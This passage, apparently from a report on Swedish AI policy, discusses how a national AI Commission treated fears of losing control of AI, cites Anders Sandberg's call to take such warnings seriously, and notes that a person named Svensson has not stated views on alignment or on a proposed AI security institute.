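The Commission had already accepted that AI might become far more capable, perhaps within a few years, and that some people fear humans could then lose control of it. It said that society should take these concerns into account, but regretted that parts of the debate had focused on "speculative risks with very low probability". In that passage it gave no estimate of the probability and no argument for why it is very low, which is a weakness in a report where it also called for evidence-based work on AI risks.

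Other Swedes take the possibility of drastic change more seriously. In *AI-kapplöpningen definierar vår framtid*, an essay for the Royal Swedish Academy of Engineering Sciences, Anders Sandberg notes that the heads of American AI companies warn of upheaval in the labour market and the human condition. He thinks Swedish decision-makers should take those warnings seriously and plan accordingly.

Svensson's own views on loss of control and alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) are unknown, and he does not appear to have discussed either in an interview, article or podcast. The published descriptions of his appearances with HiQ and on the AIAW Podcast mention the spread of AI, national strategy and future technology, but they are short and may leave out much of what was said. The response he signed in June 2025 does not comment on the proposed security institute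 either. AI Sweden had limited its comments to areas where it had particular expertise, so the omission does not show whether he supported the institute.
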